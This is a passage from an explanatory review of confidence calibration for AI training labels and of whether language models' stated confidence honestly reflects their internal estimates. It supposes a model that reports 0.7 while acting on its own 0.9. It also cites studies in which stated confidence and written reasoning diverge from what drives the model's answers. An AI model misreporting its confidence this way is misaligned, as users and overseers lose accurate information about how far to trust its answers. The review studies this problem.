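A curve fitted to one group can make another group's estimates less accurate. The analysts' curve would raise the weather curator's 0.9 to 0.99, but the correct value is 0.7, which requires an $a$ of about 0.39. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme before studying their own record.

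This curve always leaves 0.5 unchanged and never moves a forecast across it, so it can't correct the forecasts of a curator who writes 0.54 for claims that are true 30% of the time. Adding a second constant that shifts all the forecasts up or down would fix this, but each added constant takes more outcomes to estimate well. More flexible methods, such as the isotonic calibration that Ushio and colleagues use, need even more outcomes.

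A developer can apply a correction curve to the credences before training or to the model's forecasts afterwards, and should fit the curve to the set it will correct. Using the curator's curve on both would overcorrect. Mandel and Barnes describe a similar risk with human readers. Officials who know that their analysts are too timid may already treat the forecasts as more certain than stated, and they would have to stop once the analysts started making that correction themselves.

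### Test questions with known answers

If the real claims have no outcomes yet, a developer can measure curators' bias on other questions with known answers. Those answers provide outside information that the labels lack, so they can reveal an error that every curator shares.

The main difficulty is choosing the test questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Oskamp in which students and clinical psychologists used personality profiles to decide whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. In their first session, the students were right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, their accuracy was 87% and their confidence 83%. A developer who tested these students only on easy profiles would conclude that they were underconfident and raise their confidence, which would worsen their overconfidence across the full set of profiles.

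The psychology students were equally accurate on the two halves of a test, which covered different subjects, and their calibration was also the same on both. This suggests that difficulty affects calibration more than subject does. Test questions from a different field might therefore be good enough if they are as hard as the real claims. But a developer who doesn't know whether the real claims turned out to be true can only guess how hard they are.

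Trick questions also distort the measurement. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention one that asks whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which many people confidently get wrong. A short test with several such questions would make almost anyone look badly overconfident.

Developers can also use test questions to train the curators. In Oskamp's experiment, average confidence fell from 78% to 74% among students who saw their own calibration results and discussed how to improve. Their accuracy stayed at 68%. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that training improved calibration, even when it was cut to three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

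Simpler measures are less effective at reducing overconfidence. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites a review by Fischhoff, who found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions had little effect on it.

### Agreement and annotators' reliability

A developer who has several annotators per example can use their agreement as a substitute for outcomes. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* first combines an annotator's stated confidence with an equal starting probability for every class. With four classes, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75. It then adjusts this number according to how often the annotator gives a label that others also give, and how often they give one that others don't.

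Suppose an annotator gives a label in 60% of the cases where a colleague gives it and in 30% of the cases where no colleague does. The annotator's 0.75 confidence in that label becomes 0.86. With rates of 95% and 5%, it becomes 0.98. If everyone at the weather station makes the same error, they all agree, so the method treats them as highly reliable and raises their confidence when it should lower it. The paper acknowledges that the method is vulnerable when poor annotators agree.

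The paper tested the adjustment on two datasets. F1 is a measure of accuracy that here gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | F1, unadjusted soft labels | F1, adjusted | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 4 classes | 74.5 | 75.2 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Debunked COVID-19 claims, 10 classes | 71.1 | 70.4 | 0.096 | 0.118 |

The adjustment helped slightly on the first dataset and hurt on the second, which had more classes and less overlap between annotators. The test examples were mostly ones that annotators had labelled confidently and in agreement, so the ECE in the table compares the model with those labels. It can't show whether the adjustment corrected a mistake the annotators shared.

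A more elaborate approach estimates the true answers and each annotator's reliability together. In *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-Reported Confidence Scores*, Oyama, Baba and colleagues observed that some crowd workers are overconfident, some are underconfident and others judge themselves well. Their *EM-Based Inference of True Labels Using Confidence Judgments* (2013) extends the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method that estimates the true labels from the workers' answers, uses those labels to estimate how often each worker is wrong, and repeats both steps. The extended model also estimates how far to trust each worker's confidence, which made the inferred labels more accurate on real crowdsourced data.

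This method, like those that infer which preference labels are wrong, depends on people making different mistakes. If nine of ten workers believe the same misconception, it will probably rate the nine as reliable and the tenth as unreliable.

The Dawid–Skene model also needs plenty of data. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* tested a version of it without confidence scores. On the four-class tweets it did about as well as ordinary soft labels, but on the ten-class dataset its F1 was 19.6, compared with 68.2 for soft labels that also ignored confidence.

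Medical researchers face a related problem when several experts outline a tumour or an organ on a scan. *A Soft Label Method for Medical Image Segmentation with Multirater Annotations* points out that averaging the outlines keeps each expert's overconfidence about where the border runs. Its method blurs each outline first, so that pixels near a border get intermediate values. The amount of blur is fixed, like the constant in label smoothing, and doesn't depend on how wrong the experts are.

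### Using the order of credences

Another option is to ignore the credences' values and use only their order, which stays the same if they are all exaggerated in the same way. Nguyen did this with the pharmacists' scores.

Comparing every pair of examples is slow, since 1,000 examples make 499,500 pairs. In *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels*, Xue and Hauskrecht (2016) instead sort the examples into bins of equal size and train the model to put each example on the correct side of every boundary between bins. They set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples need ten bins and 9,000 comparisons with boundaries. The method also ignores small differences within a bin, which are the most likely to be noise.

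In a test on housing data with simulated probabilities, a model fitted directly to the values lost much of its AUC when random noise was added, while the binned method was the most consistent. The test did not cover a shared bias, but a uniform one would leave each example in its original bin. It could still do harm, because the method also uses a yes/no label for each example, and a curator who raises a probability from 0.3 to 0.54 turns a "no" into a "yes".

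People find it difficult to put a number on their confidence, so annotators can instead choose from a few categories, such as "agree", "weakly agree" and "neutral", as in Xue and Hauskrecht's *Active Learning of Classification Models with Likert-Scale Feedback* (2017). A developer could also use forced choices, asking annotators which of two claims is more likely to be true. Both methods produce an ordering of claims by confidence.

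Asking curators to state their confidence in another form is unlikely to help. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study in which 40 military personnel gave their confidence as either probabilities or odds, and they were substantially overconfident in both. Asking curators to choose between betting on a claim and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning would probably fail too, because a curator who sincerely believes that rain has a 90% chance will bet on rain over a lottery with an 80% chance.

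To turn a model's ranking into forecasts, a developer still has to fit a curve to outcomes, so ranking only postpones the work of the audit. The ranking is also wrong if the bias varies by subject.

### Checks when there are no outcomes

Some claims, such as those about the main cause of a historical event, will never have a recorded outcome, but a developer can still check whether a curator's credences are consistent with each other. If a curator gives 0.9 to "it will rain" and 0.3 to "it will stay dry", at least one number is wrong because they add up to 1.2. Dividing both by 1.2 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which in this case is close to the truth. Mandel and Barnes cite work by Karvetski and colleagues that improved forecasts by making related probabilities more consistent. However, a curator who gives 0.9 and 0.1 would pass this check despite being overconfident.

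Researchers can sometimes check confidence against published frequencies when individual outcomes are unavailable. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians about hypothetical patients, so there were no outcomes to check. They compared the clinicians' answers with rates from medical studies instead, and the errors were large enough to be obvious. The method is too coarse to detect small errors, since the evidence on pneumonia gave a range of 25% to 42%. Someone must also decide which patients in the studies resemble the one in question, and that judgement may be wrong.

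## Whether a calibrated number is an honest report

If a curator gives rain a probability of 0.9 on a set of mornings but it rains on only 70% of them, a developer can correct the label to 0.7. A model trained on the corrected label can learn to state 0.7, which is calibrated. That number is an honest report only if it matches the model's own estimate. Someone who repeats the weather service's calibrated 70% while privately thinking rain is 90% likely is not reporting honestly.

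The table shows the four possible combinations for mornings with a 70% chance of rain.

| Model's own estimate | Stated probability | Honest? | Calibrated? | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | yes | The model learned from many outcomes and reports what it learned |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | no | The model absorbed a curator's overconfidence and reports it |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | no | yes | The model repeats a good curator's number but estimates 0.9 itself |
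| 0.7 | 0.9 | no | no | Training rewarded the model for sounding sure |

Lin and colleagues recognised the problem of copied calibration in their work on GPT-3. A user who only reads the forecast is better off with a copied 0.7 than with an honest 0.9. But on a kind of morning the curator didn't cover, the model has no number to copy. If the model also decides whether to postpone an outdoor concert, it may act on its 0.9 while reporting 0.7 to the organisers. An honest 0.9 is easier to handle because a developer can correct it with a curve fitted to outcomes.

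In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "faithful" calibration, where stated confidence matches the model's own confidence, from "factual" calibration, where it matches accuracy. They note a trade-off between the two. If a model's own estimate for the rain mornings is 0.9, it can't state a number that is both faithful and factual until it learns a better estimate.

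### Whether a model has an estimate of its own

All this assumes that the model has an estimate to report. Keeling and Street (2024) examine that assumption in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Philosophers usually treat a credence, or degree of confidence, as a mental state that, together with desires, helps cause a person's actions. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean that the models literally have such states. They find this plausible but consider the evidence inconclusive.

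A model saying it is 75% sure is weak evidence that it actually has that level of confidence, because training teaches it to reproduce how people talk. Probes, small networks that read a model's internal activity, provide somewhat better evidence, because some can tell true statements from false ones better than chance. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but that information need not be a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. A later survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes the more sceptical view that models have no real cognition and only replicate patterns of behaviour from their training data.

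A test of honesty still requires something to compare the stated number with. Asking the model again is not enough, since it may write "75%" in one run and "90%" in the next.

Researchers often use repeated sampling, in which they ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. But the counts depend on settings the user chooses. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3 at the usual temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it answers "Canberra" 84% of the time, and at a temperature of 2, 60% of the time. A common setting that discards unlikely tokens could raise Canberra's share to 100%. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and discarding nothing. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies should reveal a credence.

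A language model assigns next-token probabilities to wordings rather than claims, and adding up the probabilities of paraphrases doesn't fully solve this problem. If the model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. The probabilities also change when a researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning.

These doubts count more against precise claims, such as that a model's credence is exactly 0.7, than against comparisons. If sampling, token probabilities and probes all suggest that a model is less sure of one answer than of another, but it states 95% confidence in both, its reports omit that difference.

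### Where the stated number comes from

Since 2024, researchers have looked inside models for the source of their stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model computes its confidence when it processes the request for a rating or has already done so by the end of its answer. They gave the model, mainly Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and then asked it to rate its confidence.

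The evidence suggests that the model computes its confidence before it is asked for a rating. A language model processes text in order, so at the line break after the answer it has not yet read the request. But Kumaran and colleagues could raise or lower the later rating by altering the model's internal activity at that line break. The same change one token later had no effect. When they copied the activity at the line break from a question on which the model had low confidence into one on which it had high confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

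The rating also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while internal activity at the line break explained 38%. The main pattern held on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and in two other models.

This is the best evidence so far that a stated confidence reports something the model has already computed, but that may not be the model's best available information. An earlier study found that the internal signal for accuracy is almost perpendicular to the signal for stated confidence, so a model could report one internal quantity faithfully while not using another that predicts its mistakes better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small instruction-tuned models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. On the same questions, probes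 separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence does little better than chance.

### How closely stated and internal confidence agree

The broadest comparison is *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 open-weight models on eight tasks with fixed answer options and two with free answers. On the fixed-option tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the rating with the softmax probability of the chosen option.

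The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when each was averaged over every combination of model, task and prompt. The correlation averaged only 0.135 question by question. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer depends on this weaker, question-level correlation.

Some of the weakness is due to a lack of variation. If a model outputs "9" for almost everything, its ratings can't track its token probabilities, and the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models also cluster near 1. Instruction-tuned models gave worse-calibrated ratings than base models, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191.

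Adding criticism, praise or even irrelevant text to the start of the prompt raised stated confidence and made it track the token probabilities less closely. An instruction to reflect those probabilities made no significant difference. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that either stated confidence or token probability can look better for the same answers, depending on how researchers measure the two.

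Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, instead used probes to study an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Confidence estimates from a probe of its internal activity had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for its stated confidence.

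The result is weaker evidence than it looks for the title's suggestion that the model's internal confidence was more accurate than its stated confidence. The researchers trained the probe on whether past forecasts had been correct, so it used outcome data, as a recalibration curve does. It also ranked forecasts no better than the stated numbers did, with an AUC of about 0.76 for both. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from rescaling the same information. In a mathematics test with a model already trained for calibration, stated confidence corrected with outcomes had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

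The evidence from another model, GLM-4.5-Air, is stronger. The probe's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence, and a clear advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning had revealed its answer or probability. Rescaling the stated numbers could not have produced that gain. The model's internal activity contained information about which forecasts were right that was missing from the stated numbers.

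Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to where a forecast comes from. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A 32-billion-parameter version stated nearly the same confidence when the researchers made it answer without reasoning.

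### Training for faithful reports

Liu and colleagues tried to train faithfulness directly. Their models write a confidence score after each sentence of an answer. Training rewards scores that closely match how consistently the model gives the same statement across repeated samples. It also rewards correct answers and ordinary calibration. The model then predicts how faithful its own scores are, and training gives extra weight to responses with above-average faithfulness if that prediction is accurate.

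A second model can then turn the numbers into phrases such as "probably". The table gives average results on ten sets of questions, where a faithfulness of 1 is perfect. The researchers gave the two large models a prompt to help them express uncertainty.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, confidence in words | 0.82 | 41% |
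| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, confidence in words | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, special prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, special prompt | 0.70 | 78% |

The improvement carried over well beyond the one dataset that supplied the training questions. But the test measures honesty by repeated sampling, the same stand-in that the training rewarded, so all the doubts that Keeling and Street raise about that stand-in apply to the test too.

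The Llama result is also a real example of a model honestly reporting a poor estimate. After training, the Brier score of its sampled confidence was 0.26. The model was right 41% of the time, so always stating 41% would have scored 0.24, which is slightly better. The model had learned to report how consistent its answers were, but that consistency was a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Scientist AI

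Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a model whose output is itself the estimate, so that there is no separate report to distort. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-step argument for the model's accuracy.

1. A program labels every training record either as a direct observation or as something that somebody said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false.
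2. When a record says that somebody claimed something, the model must also consider whether the claim is true, as one possible explanation of why the person made it. Training therefore teaches the model to assign probabilities to facts, even in fields where the data consist almost entirely of people's statements.
3. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior, which is what the data imply given the starting assumptions. With enough computation, the model should approach it.
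4. As it does, cases in which the model is nearly certain but the posterior is not should become vanishingly rare.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a newspaper prints "rain tomorrow" before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. A model that imitates the newspaper would learn to write "rain tomorrow". The posterior probability of rain after such a headline is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}=0.63$$

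Under the same approach, the developer would record that a curator gave a claim a credence of 0.9, rather than train the model to output 0.9 itself. The model would then infer how likely the claim is to be true. If the data also include the outcomes of the curator's past forecasts, the model could learn that claims she rates at 0.9 are true about 70% of the time. Without outcomes or other evidence about her reliability, it would have to rely on its starting assumptions, so the developer would still need an audit.

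Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the model's answers after deployment. This rules out rewarding answers because users like them. The ban also supports their separate safety argument that a dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training would favor such a model.

The accuracy argument depends on strong assumptions. The data must be informative and not selected to mislead. Facts must explain people's statements more compactly than a separate account of each speaker would. The phrase "x is true" must come to mean for the model what it means for people. Bengio and colleagues also assume that training converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions the model will face, and the fourth step follows almost immediately from that assumption. They list requirements for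 the program that labels the records but give no algorithm for it, and they report no experiments.

### Why average calibration is not enough

The fourth step requires more than calibration. If a model states 0.96 for each of 100 claims and 96 are true, it is perfectly calibrated. But the evidence might make 92 of the claims certain and leave the other eight at 50%, with four of those eight turning out true. The model is far too confident about those eight claims, but this doesn't show up in the average over all 100, just as a forecaster's ignorance doesn't show up in the average if they always state the base rate.

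Bengio and colleagues therefore compare the model's probability $Q$ with the posterior $P$ on each question. For a small tolerance $\rho$, the model fails on a question if

$$Q>1-\frac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P<1-\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q<\frac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P>\rho$$

With $\rho$ at 0.1, a model fails if it states more than 0.95 when the evidence supports less than 0.9. The calibrated model above fails on eight claims in 100. The standard requires the share of such failures to shrink towards zero as training continues. This is much harder to check than calibration, which a developer can measure by counting outcomes, because it depends on the posterior, which the developer can't look up.

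The standard doesn't guarantee truth either. The posterior can be wrong if the data or the starting assumptions are bad, and a few rare questions can still get overconfident answers. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its outputs. They call an answer "honest" if it follows from the evidence without any strategy behind it. A model could meet that standard on every question a developer asks and still act on a different internal estimate in other situations.

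### What the user reads

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, emphasizes that calibration scores apply to probabilities, while users usually see only sentences. In DeVilling's example, a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But every reply reads "The answer is X", so the user can't tell that three in ten are wrong.

The objection applies to methods that adjust only the softmax probabilities, such as label smoothing and temperature scaling. It is weaker against ConfTuner and RLCR, which train the number the model writes in its answer, but it applies again if an application hides that number from users.

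DeVilling wants models to match their wording to their evidence, stating near-certain claims plainly and openly expressing doubt about weak ones. The paper reports no experiments, and there is no agreed way to compute its proposed measure, the ratio of confidence to evidence. Liu and colleagues apply the idea in the second step of their method, where another model converts confidence scores into suitable phrases. In their tests, the conversion preserved most or all of the faithfulness of the numbers.

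DeVilling blames models' habit of plain assertion on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Some of the evidence is indirect. In one medical study the paper cites, evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' for quality and empathy, but nobody separately checked the answers' accuracy. More directly, Zhou and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that human raters marked down expressions of doubt.

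Newer results are consistent with this account but don't settle it. The instruction-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested were more overconfident than the base models, but instruction tuning involves more than raters' preferences. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators preferred their method's expressions of doubt to those of an earlier method about 96% of the time. The earlier method repeated the same stock phrases, so part of what raters dislike may be clumsy hedging. But both methods expressed doubt, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have preferred a flat assertion.

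Even a mild dislike of doubt among raters could have a large effect, because their approval is not a proper scoring rule. If raters prefer the unhedged version of an answer 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is right, a model rewarded only for approval does best by never hedging, even when it estimates a 0.7 probability that its answer is right.
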